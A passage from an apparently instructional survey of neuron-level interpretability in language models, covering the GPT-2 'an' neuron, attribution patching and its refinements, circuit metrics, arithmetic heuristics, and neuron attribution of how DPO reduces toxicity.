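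Neuron 892 has a higher dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model has as high a dot product with " an". The tokens with the next highest dot products are mostly variants such as " An", "An" and "an". The neuron, in effect, adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. Patching alone could not have shown this, because the neuron could have changed the logit difference in the same way by lowering the logit of " a" or by writing something that a later neuron turns into " an".

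Some other neurons have fairly high dot products with " an", though well below that of neuron 892. The model may use these neurons in other contexts, which would explain some of the noise in the graph.

Later work routinely uses the calculation to describe neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) treats a neuron's dot products with the whole vocabulary as a distribution and measures its kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from all the others. A neuron with high kurtosis acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same statistic to five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starts. They found many neurons that make a coherent set of tokens, such as year numbers, more likely, and others that make such a set less likely.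 The first kind becomes more common from about the middle of the model, while the second kind dominates at the very end. Several neurons often affect the same set, so " an", which nearly has a single neuron of its own, may not be typical.

In gated models, the dot product can suggest the opposite of what a neuron usually does. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights closely match "again", which suggests that it promotes that word. But on 67.7% of tokens its gate value is positive and its other input value is negative, so its activation is negative and it lowers the logit of "again". It raises "again" in contexts such as "once again", where both values are negative and their product is positive, but this happens on only 17% of tokens. GPT-2's neurons can reverse their effect only slightly, because GELU's negative values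 are tiny. In a Llama or Qwen model, it helps to check the sign of the activation before interpreting the output weights.

### Searching for other token neurons

If the output weights identify the " an" neuron, they might identify neurons for other tokens without any patching. Miller and Neo found the neuron with the highest dot product for each token and calculated the gap between it and the second-highest. They reasoned that a large gap would mean the model depends on that one neuron for the token, so the neuron's activation should closely track the token's prediction.

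This search led them to neuron 1921 in layer 28, for the token " though". Its graph of activation against prediction was much messier than the one for " an" because, as passages on Neuroscope showed, the neuron is also active before " however". Its dot product with that token is high too. Whenever the neuron was active and the model predicted " however", this counted as a failure on the graph. They had checked that no other neuron had a high dot product with " though", but not whether this neuron had a high dot product with other tokens.

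They repaired the search by requiring both. A neuron and a token now form a pair only if each is the other's best match. Writing c(i, t) for the dot product of neuron i's output weights with token t, the score of a pair is

score(i, t) = [c(i, t) − highest c(i, other token)] × [c(i, t) − highest c(other neuron, t)]

The first bracket is small for the " though" neuron because " however" scores almost as high. By this measure, the best pair in GPT-2 Large is neuron 4142 in layer 33 with the token "i". The activations of the top five neurons all correlated strongly with the prediction of their tokens. One of the five, neuron 4549 in layer 34, is paired with "an" without the leading space. This is a separate token from " an", which has a different neuron.

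The variants of " an" did not spoil its graph in the way that " however" spoiled the graph for " though", and Miller and Neo are not sure why. They suggest that "An" and " An" are too rare to matter, and that "an" has a noticeably lower dot product with neuron 892.

The five successes came from the top of the ranking, so they do not show how well the score works lower in the ranking. Miller and Neo say they do not know whether the dot product measures the extent to which a neuron predicts its token in general. Several weaker neurons together, or attention heads, might produce the same token, and later layers might cancel what the neuron adds.

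Nanda had hoped for a replication in other models, and Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) provided a partial one in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They score each neuron by its highest dot product with any token and call the high scorers "next-token neurons". They studied these neurons in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, an open family of models, then looked for the attention heads that activate them. In layer 31 of GPT-2 Large alone, they list neurons for "only", "together" and "number". The best neuron for a token in that model tends to be in a late layer. The results support the idea that neurons tied to single tokens are common, but they did not repeat the patching experiment on "a" and "an" in other models.

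### Objections and replies

In *All of Clement Neo's Comments + Replies*, a commenter called scasper asks why the two researchers chose "a" against "an" over another simple choice, such as "this" against "that". The concern was that someone could try many similar tasks and publish the one that gave a clean result. The researchers replied that it was the first task they had tried, and that they kept going because they were excited to see a single neuron perform it. If so, they did not select the task for its result. The task was still a favourable one, with two competing tokens and a simple rule, so success on it is little evidence of how often a single neuron is responsible for a behaviour.

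Neo also conceded that the patch shows the neuron's importance only for this prompt, and said this was why they had looked at the wider dataset and the output weights. Those checks support the claim that the neuron promotes " an" in general, but they cannot show that it would recover 50% on another pair, or even rank first. Running the loop on several dozen pairs with different nouns would settle that, though each pair would take 5,120 runs.

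Another commenter asked why Miller and Neo used the dot product rather than cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. A neuron's output weights could be long merely because its input weights are short. Miller and Neo answered that length matters because a neuron whose output weights point in the same direction as another's, but are 100 times as long, has 100 times the effect on the logit. This is true when the two neurons' activations are equal, which they need not be. With max(0, z) as the nonlinearity, one could double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights without changing the model's behaviour. GELU breaks this symmetry, and weight decay, which penalises large weights in training, makes a large imbalance between a neuron's input and output weights unlikely. Miller and Neo accepted that the scale of the input weights deserved attention, and suggested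 a score that takes it into account.

Comparing raw dot products between neurons could be even more misleading in gated models, because multiplying a neuron's row of W_up by any nonzero number and dividing its column of W_down by the same number doesn't change the model's output. Cosine similarity is unaffected by this rescaling, but it can rank a neuron with a negligible effect above an important one. For a given prompt, multiplying a neuron's dot product by its activation gives its direct contribution, so neither measure is needed on its own.

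The largest gap in the study is its account of what activates neuron 892. Miller and Neo briefly compared the neuron's input weights with the residual stream after each layer. The match begins to build at layer 16, and no single layer stands out. It then increases a lot after the MLP block of layer 31, which is too late to affect the neuron. They think this increase comes mostly from the neuron's own output, because its input weights also point towards " an", though less closely than its output weights do. If that is right, the neuron partly amplifies a preference for " an" that is already in the stream, and patching it has found a late step in the computation. The step that identifies "apple" as starting with a vowel sound must come earlier.

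Two recent studies of other models suggest what that earlier part may look like. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) fitted a linear map that predicts the word after the article from the residual stream before the model has chosen the article. In late layers, that word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They then used the map to find a direction in the stream that separates upcoming words that start with a vowel sound from those that start with a consonant. Changing the stream along this direction reversed up to 84–90% of the choices between "a" and "an" in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models therefore seem to predict the noun first and choose the article to match it. Kim and Lee did not identify the components that do this.

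Hanna and Ameisen came closer to identifying components in Qwen-3 by replacing each MLP block with a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the block's output using only a few active units at a time. In the 14-billion-parameter model, units that represent "accountant" are active before the article and promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such units to zero, the probability of the right article fell when that article was "an" but hardly changed when it was "a". This fits the lens result in GPT-2 Large, where " a" is the default. Much of the units' influence passed through other units that promote the article itself. Neuron 892 looks like a counterpart of these article-promoting units, but neither study examined GPT-2 Large.

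### Choices the loop leaves open

The pseudocode does not fix the positions P. Patching a neuron at every position at once takes no extra runs, but the score then mixes the neuron's effect at "apple" with its effect at the end of the prompt. Patching each position separately takes more runs, but only positions from the changed word onward need testing. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical before the changed word and a patch there has no effect. In the apple prompt this leaves four tokens, which take 20,480 runs to cover. If the layer sweep has already singled out a position, it makes sense to start there.

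The loop also scores neurons one at a time, but a behaviour may need several. The usual extension is to patch the k highest-scoring neurons together and measure how recovery changes with k. Recovery need not rise steadily. In layer 31 it is 50% with one neuron patched and 49% with all 5,120, so if some of the other neurons help and some hurt, it must exceed 50% at some k in between. Ranking by single scores can also leave out a neuron that matters only in combination with another, like the input x in the two-neuron model.

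The last choice is whether to search one layer or all of them. Half of the logit difference in the apple prompt lies outside layer 31's MLP block, so patching that layer's neurons can't account for it. The layer sweep can miss other layers worth searching, because a layer with a strong neuron scores about zero if its other neurons cancel that neuron's effect. Finding such a neuron would require searching every layer, which takes 184,320 runs for one prompt pair in GPT-2 Large and over 18 million for a hundred pairs.

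## Scoring every neuron at once with gradients

Searching every layer of GPT-2 Large for one prompt pair takes 184,320 runs because each run patches a single neuron. Gradients can estimate the results of all those patches from three passes through the model. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that activation changes, including its effects through later components. In training, a forward pass (an ordinary run) is followed by a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from output to input to find how much each weight affected the error. The same backward pass can give the gradient for every activation.

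### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed multiplying this gradient by the change in activation that a patch would cause:

score of neuron i = (n_i clean − n_i corrupted) × ∂LD/∂n_i

The gradient comes from the corrupted run, so the score estimates the effect of denoising. To estimate the effect of noising, the researcher takes the gradient from the clean run and swaps the two activations in the subtraction. The score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it would be exact if the gradient stayed constant from one activation to the other.

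The two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so scoring every neuron at every position takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

For a neuron, the gradient has a simple form. The neuron influences the rest of the model only by adding n_i·w_out,i to the residual stream, so

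∂LD/∂n_i = w_out,i · g_l

where g_l is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the stream after layer l. After the last layer, g is just u_right − u_wrong, apart from normalisation. The score of a last-layer neuron is therefore its direct effect, computed from the same kind of dot product that Miller and Neo used for neuron 892. In earlier layers, g_l also includes the estimated responses of everything that comes later, so the score estimates a total effect.

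The scores of all the neurons in one layer add up to the score of that layer's MLP output. Scores from different layers do not add up in this way, because the change in a later neuron's activation already includes the influence of neurons in earlier layers.

### The estimates on the two-neuron model

In the two-neuron model from the first section, the logit difference is 0.5a + b, and b = max(0, 1.5a + x − 2). The gradient with respect to a is 0.5 while B is off and 2 while it is on. Attribution patching gives these estimates:

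| Patch | Change in activation | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, with clean a | +2 | 0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| Corrupted, with clean x | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean b | +2 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Clean, with corrupted a | −2 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| Clean, with corrupted x | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean, with corrupted b | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Both errors concern A and come from B's threshold. In the corrupted run, B is far below its threshold, so a small increase in a has no effect on it, and the gradient reflects only the direct 0.5a. But the real patch is large enough to switch B on. In the clean run, B is on, and the estimate is calculated as if b would keep falling as a falls, but b stops at 0.

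The estimates for B are exact because the logit difference is linear in b. They would not be exact if the researcher used B's value before the nonlinearity. This input sum rises from −2 to 2 between the two runs, but the gradient at −2 is zero, so the estimate would be 0 when the true effect is 2. It is therefore better to use the activation after the nonlinearity for gradient estimates, even though an actual patch has the same effect on either side.

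### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients, a method originally designed to attribute a network's output to its inputs, corrects the errors in the estimates of A's effect. It averages the gradient along the path between two values instead of using the gradient at one end. In the corrupted run, where x is 0, B switches on when a reaches 4/3. As a goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 0.5 for the first two thirds of the path and 2 for the last third, which averages to 1. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives the true effect of 2. In the clean run, where x is 1, B is on whenever a is above 2/3, so the average gradient is 1.5 and the effect is 3, which is also correct.

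A program has to approximate the average from a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points give 2.2 and 3.1.

Doing this for one neuron at a time would be pointless, because a single patched run gives the exact effect with less computation than ten gradients. The method saves time only if many activations move along their paths together, and the scores then split the joint effect among the activations. Suppose a goes from 0 to 2 while x goes from 0 to 1, and B switches on halfway. The scores are 2.5 for a and 0.5 for x, which add up to 3, the whole gap between the two runs. Neither score equals the effect of any single patch, but x, which denoising misses entirely, now has a nonzero score.

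### Neurons that the gradient misses

Underestimating a neuron's score is worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate only wastes one patch, while an underestimate can mean that nobody patches the neuron and the whole finding is missed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) searched for such misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, found two common causes, and tried to fix both.

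The first is saturation, where a nonlinearity is flat at the current value but not at the patched one, as B is in the corrupted run. The clearest cases were attention queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to a query barely change it, though a full patch might change it a lot. The fix recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. It doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons.

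The second cause, cancellation, does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the score is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. A remedy called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −0.9, the estimate rises to 1. In a 36-layer model, the average for this neuron would be about 0.04, still too low but four times as high as before.

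The two repairs make up AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it in Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, with Beijing in the corrupted version. They treated each MLP neuron at each position as a separate unit and counted the runs required to find and confirm the ones with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer runs than any method that did not use gradients, and GradDrop ranked higher the three neurons that plain attribution patching had most underestimated. For two of these, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. Such misses were a small minority, since finding 90% of the important neurons took far fewer runs than finding them all.

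GradDrop is less necessary when a researcher averages over many prompts, because a neuron whose effects cancel on one prompt pair may not do so on the next. Kramár and colleagues tested this for neurons on a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an", the choice Miller and Neo studied on a single pair. They recommend AtP* for single pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons over a whole set. They average the absolute values of the scores, so that a neuron that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still stands out.

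These experiments measured how well the scores rank neurons, not how close they come to the true effects. The gradient can still miss a neuron that matters, so the paper adds a check. The researcher sets aside the top-scoring neurons, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given neuron. Assuming that effects roughly add up, this gives an upper limit on the largest effect the scores could have missed.

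*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder, and computes the quadratic term from how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. This helps where a nonlinearity bends gradually, but it would not help with A, because the gradient is constant on either side of B's threshold and gives no sign that a threshold is near.

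### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula for the score but changes how the backward pass computes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. The forward pass stays as it is. In the backward pass, parts of the nonlinear operations count as constants:

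| Operation | Result | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by its size | The size |
| GELU or SiLU | z times a multiplier that depends on z | The multiplier |
| Attention | Weighted sum of the value vectors | The weights |
| Gated product | One input times the other | Nothing, but each input gets half the gradient |

For GELU and SiLU, the multiplier is the average slope of the function between 0 and z. RelP therefore does at each nonlinearity roughly what integrated gradients do along a whole path, without the extra passes. The multiplier can differ greatly from the ordinary gradient. At SiLU's minimum, near z = −1.28, the ordinary gradient is zero, so everything that feeds the neuron through that input scores zero, but the multiplier is still about 0.22.

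For max(0, z), the average slope and the ordinary gradient are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. RelP would therefore make the same errors as attribution patching on the two-neuron model, giving 1 instead of 2 and 4 instead of 3. It corrects distortions from smooth nonlinearities, normalisation and gates, but its estimates can still be wrong when a patch pushes a later neuron across a threshold.

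The half rule prevents double counting in a gated MLP, where the hidden activation is a product of two values that both depend on the residual stream. Suppose the values are 3 and 2 (with SiLU's multiplier absorbed into the first), so their product is 6. The gradient with respect to each value is the other value, so the first scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6. These scores add up to 12, twice the output. Halving both gradients reduces each score to 3, and the total then matches the output. Without this rule, the score would double at every gated block along a path, and ten such blocks would inflate it by a factor of 1,024.

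Once the multipliers, sizes and attention weights are held constant, every step outside the gated product is linear, so its output is exactly the sum of its inputs times their gradients. The half rule makes this true of the gated product too. So if the researcher multiplies each gradient by the activation itself, rather than by its change between two prompts, the residual stream's scores add up to the logit difference at every layer. Constant terms such as biases would account for part of the total, but Llama's MLPs have none. With paired prompts, the sum is only approximate because the multipliers differ between the two prompts.

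Because RelP freezes the attention weights, no gradient flows through them, so a neuron that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends gets a score of zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 "John and Mary" prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The comparison summed the scores over each MLP block's output, so the low figure for attribution patching applies to whole blocks rather than single neurons. A single neuron changes the stream much less than a whole block, so a straight-line estimate suits it better, and in Pythia-12B such estimates ranked neurons well.

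Normalisation helps to explain why the effects of large patches are harder to estimate. When a patch replaces a vector with one that has a different direction but about the same length, the full gradient leaves some of the old vector's contribution in the estimate. It gives no weight to the part of the change that points along the old vector, because lengthening or shortening a vector makes no difference after normalisation. Computing the gradient with the length held constant removes the old vector's contribution completely. Nanda had already found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for an entire residual stream.

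### The agreement benchmark

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual MLP neurons. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a benchmark of four subject–verb agreement tasks. The counterfactual prompt in each pair, which plays the part of the corrupted prompt, changes the number of the noun that controls the verb:

| Task | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual prompt | Verb |
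|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

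For each task, they averaged every unit's score over 300 training pairs and took the k units with the highest scores as the circuit. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. They then tested circuits for many values of k on 40 held-out pairs, mean-ablating every unit of that type outside the circuit. They used the scores only to choose the units and ran the tests on the original model with real interventions, so an inaccurate gradient can't inflate a circuit's test result.

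Two measures describe the result. With m for the average logit difference, M for the intact model, C for the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every unit of the type under test ablated,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit works normally, and it should be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when everything except the circuit works normally, and it should be 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower value means a more complete circuit.

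The two-neuron model shows that neither measure has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a and b both average 1, while x keeps its clean value because it comes from an attention head and the ablation covers only neurons. The intact model gives a logit difference of 3, and ablating both neurons gives 1.5. If only A works normally, the logit difference is 2 and the faithfulness is 33%. If only B works normally, it receives the average value of a and outputs 0.5, which lowers the logit difference to 1. Its faithfulness is −33%, below the 0% of an empty circuit. The completeness of the circuit containing only A is therefore also −33%.

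Arora and colleagues first compared the neurons' hidden activations with the entries of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, scoring each unit with integrated gradients at ten points. In this experiment, hidden activations gave circuits about a hundredth the size of those built from MLP outputs. The scores of hidden activations also varied more widely, with more extreme values, and the top ones came from many layers, while the top-scoring entries of the MLP outputs were nearly all in the last two layers.

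They also compared the neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active units, called features, from a much larger set. Researchers train SAEs because they expect a feature to correspond to one meaningful thing more often than a neuron does. With integrated gradients, the neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

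RelP closed that gap, with about 200 neurons coming close to perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with the SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so these circuits contain fewer than one neuron in 2,000. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. It also improved the results for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and slightly improved those for SAEs on MLP outputs, but not those for SAEs on the residual stream.

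The comparison gives SAEs one advantage. An SAE doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, and the test allows the leftover error into the circuit as a unit of its own. This error term can contain a lot of information that no feature describes. Neurons have no error term because they are part of the model itself. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that leaving out the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs severely damaged the model's performance, while leaving out those of the MLP and attention SAEs did less harm.

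The same Pythia-70M experiment seems to contradict the result for Llama. About 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's behaviour on three agreement tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. That work followed an earlier set-up whose "neurons", according to Arora and colleagues, were entries of the MLP outputs. This may explain most of the difference, though Pythia-70M is also more than 100 times smaller than the Llama model and has no gated MLPs.

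The highest-scoring neurons also make sense for the task. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in middle layers. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the last few layers and related to the upcoming verb. Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects in English, appeared at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

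It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from RelP itself. The agreement experiment compared it with integrated gradients but not with plain attribution patching, which also takes one backward pass. RelP and plain attribution patching have been compared on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. One of its measures is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. In Llama 3.1, both methods averaged 0.08 over five tasks. Each did better on two tasks, and they tied on the fifth.

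### Without counterfactual prompts

For many behaviours, nobody knows how to write a matching prompt that differs in the right way. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with only the original prompts, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient. This estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. The method needs no second prompt, but the metric still compared the correct verb form with an incorrect one.

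Hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the test replaced the neurons outside the circuit with their averages or with zero.

Dropping the second prompt changes which neurons can score highly. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts has a paired score of zero, but its unpaired score can be large if its output weights favour one verb form, even though the neuron has nothing to do with the subject's number.

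The advantage of hidden activations over MLP outputs also holds outside Llama. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller, and the neurons came close to SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features. The larger SAEs didn't give noticeably smaller circuits. Gemma-2-9B, tested with the smaller SAEs, showed the same pattern. All these results concern one well-defined grammatical behaviour with two possible answers, so they don't show that 200 neurons would be enough for less regular behaviour.

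### From scores to patches

A high score suggests that a neuron matters, but only patching can confirm it. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch neurons in decreasing order of score, which reveals any that scored too high. In GPT-2 Large, scoring every neuron on one prompt pair and then patching the top 200 would take about as much computation as 204 runs, compared with 184,320 for patching every neuron. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) likewise treat unpaired RelP scores as hypotheses and test the neurons by intervention.

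The confirmed effects can also improve the remaining scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches some components exactly, learns how far off their estimates were, and uses this to correct the estimates for other components or prompts. It warns that even accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. The input x in the two-neuron model is an example, since its score of 0 from the corrupted run is exactly right.

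## How neurons in different layers add up in the final vector

A list of high-scoring neurons doesn't explain how they produce an answer together. Part of the explanation is plain addition in the residual stream.

### Each neuron's direct contribution

The final vector is a sum that includes the term n_i·w_out,i for every neuron in every layer. Write d for u_right − u_wrong, and s for the number by which the final normalisation divides the vector. The contribution of neuron i to the logit difference is then

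contribution of neuron i = n_i · (w_out,i · d) / s

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. The normalisation's other steps, such as subtracting the mean, are linear and can be built into the vectors u_t.

The formula does not depend on the neuron's layer, so two neurons with the same activation and output weights contribute equally, even if one is in layer 3 and the other in layer 30. The earlier neuron's output may also affect later layers, but the formula includes those effects in the later components' contributions. The sum includes only neurons at the last token position, because neurons at earlier positions can affect the final vector only through attention.

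As an example, take a model whose residual stream has two entries, with d = (3, 0), so that only the first entry affects the logit difference. The normalisation divides the vector by its length. Three neurons produce the whole final vector:

| Layer | Activation | Output weights | Vector added | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (4, 1) | (8, 2) | +1.6 |
| 7 | 3 | (3, 2) | (9, 6) | +1.8 |
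| 9 | 1 | (−5, 1) | (−5, 1) | −1.0 |
| Total | | | (12, 9) | +2.4 |

The length of (12, 9) is 15, so each contribution is the first entry times 3/15. The layer 9 neuron's contribution to the right answer is negative, but the other two neurons' contributions outweigh it.

Many small contributions can outweigh a large one if enough of them have the same sign. Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute either +0.001 or −0.001. If half are positive, the sum is zero, but if 55% are positive, the sum is 1.0. A ranking of single neurons would show no unusually large contribution in either case.

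### "Greater than" in GPT-2 Small

Some behaviours need more than one neuron. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied one in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 32. They used 120 nouns and varied the century and the start year. Since many end years are correct, they measured the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total probability of all other years. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

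They began with whole components, using path patching, which changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. The corrupted prompts replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, which makes almost any end year correct. On the direct route to the logits, the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 11, the last four in the model, mattered most, along with one attention head. Other heads bring the start year to the last position, where these blocks can use it.

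The four blocks differ in how much they affect the answer directly and how much they affect it through later blocks. Corrupting the direct route from block 10 lowered performance by 56%, while corrupting its routes through later blocks lowered it by 16%. For block 8, the figures were 14% and 39%, so it acts mostly through later blocks. Block 9 was about evenly split, and block 11 has only the direct route. Hanna and colleagues examined block 10 more closely because it clearly contributes to the answer directly.

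They then patched the direct route of each of its 3,072 neurons separately. Most had almost no effect. For the neurons that did matter, they calculated the direct contribution to every possible end year, for every start year. With x for the start year and y for the end year, this is, apart from normalisation,

contribution to the logit of y = n_i(x) · (w_out,i · u_y)

The first factor depends only on the start year and the second only on the end year. A neuron therefore has one fixed profile over the end years, and the start year only makes that profile stronger or weaker. To compute "greater than" by itself, a neuron would need a profile whose cutoff moves with the start year.

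The top ten neurons added together give a rough version of "greater than", although their individual profiles look little like the task. For example, the fourth most important neuron always raises the scores of later years, and the tenth lowers the score of every end year when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few correct answers remain. Adding together the top 100 or 200 neurons gives a sharper version, with a consistent step between the start year and the year after it.

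The approximation probably improves slowly because ten neurons can combine only ten profiles, while an exact cutoff at each of the 97 start years would require 97 independent ones. GPT-2 manages without an exact cutoff, and it can also use three other MLP blocks.

Hanna and colleagues left the final normalisation out of their attributions, so they checked the results by patching the direct routes of the top ten neurons, singly and as a group. The patterns were the same and differed only in size. For these neurons, adding the contributions was a good description of what happens.

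The same components are also active on other prompts. They handle a price range, such as "from $ 1732 to $ 17", but they also become active when they shouldn't. When the prompt gives the year the war ended and GPT-2 has to complete the year it started, GPT-2 still predicts a later year.

### Arithmetic in Llama 3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar kind of sum in Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models are much larger than GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, so the way GPT-2 Small handles years may not be just a peculiarity of a weak model. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", whose operands and results are each a single token. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 problems that the model solved correctly.

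They first patched single attention heads and MLP blocks, using another randomly chosen problem as the corrupted prompt. In Llama 3 8B, few heads mattered, and these copied the operands and the operator to the last position. The MLP blocks in the middle and late layers had strong effects at that position. To narrow the search, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the answer. It succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, so they patched single neurons only at that position and only in the MLP blocks of the upper half of the model.

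For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues preserved most of the model's performance by keeping 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, and setting the other neurons in those layers to their average activations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation, so they analysed the four operations separately.

They then looked at which problems activated each neuron. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. An automatic procedure compared each neuron's most activating problems with the problems that fit a simple pattern, and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. It matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one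 pattern, and they call the result a bag of heuristics.

A sum of imprecise patterns can give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 for every number from 140 to 160, and a third adds 1 for every number ending in 8. The logit of 158, the answer to 226 − 68, then rises by 3, while the logits of 148, 157 and 168 each rise by only 2.

Setting all the neurons of one pattern to zero lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was usually smaller on problems that did not fit it. Accuracy did not collapse, which is consistent with several other patterns supporting the same answer. However, some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their pattern, which could also have limited the drop.

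There is less evidence about the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. This suggests that the neurons' total contribution matters more than their number. But the calculation omits what the same neurons added to the logit of the wrong answer the model gave. It also omits neurons that act through later neurons, as many neurons that respond to a single operand appear to do.

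The study supports the account based on GPT-2 in larger models and with a wider range of patterns, but it does not establish that all language models calculate this way. Nikankin and colleagues themselves defined the patterns, and they note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Small shifts that reduce toxicity

In the two number tasks, a small share of the neurons gave a good approximation, but when training makes a model less toxic, the relevant sum can include most of the network's neurons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely. Lee and colleagues (2024) attributed its effect on toxic language in GPT-2 Medium to a few neurons that promote toxic words and become less active after training. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested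 this explanation in GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B.

Toxicity has no single right and wrong token, so they needed a substitute for d. They trained a linear classifier to tell toxic comments from others by the residual stream after the last layer, and used its weight vector p as the toxicity direction. A neuron's reduction in toxicity is then

reduction_i = (n_i·w_out,i before DPO − n_i·w_out,i after DPO) · p / |p|

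This is direct attribution applied to a change in the model instead of a change in the prompt. Yang and colleagues scored the neurons of all layers at once instead of sweeping through the layers. They averaged activations over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text, then added up the scores by layer. The reduction was largest in later layers, but they caution that this may partly be because the toxicity direction comes from the last layer.

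The output weights hardly changed during training, and typical shifts in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less toxicity, and the rest contributed more. The overall reduction is therefore what remains after much of the change cancels out, as in the example of 10,000 neurons above.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less toxicity into four groups, according to whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, since a negative activation reverses a neuron's effect. They then set the groups' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO, one group after another. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the text from 0 to 1:

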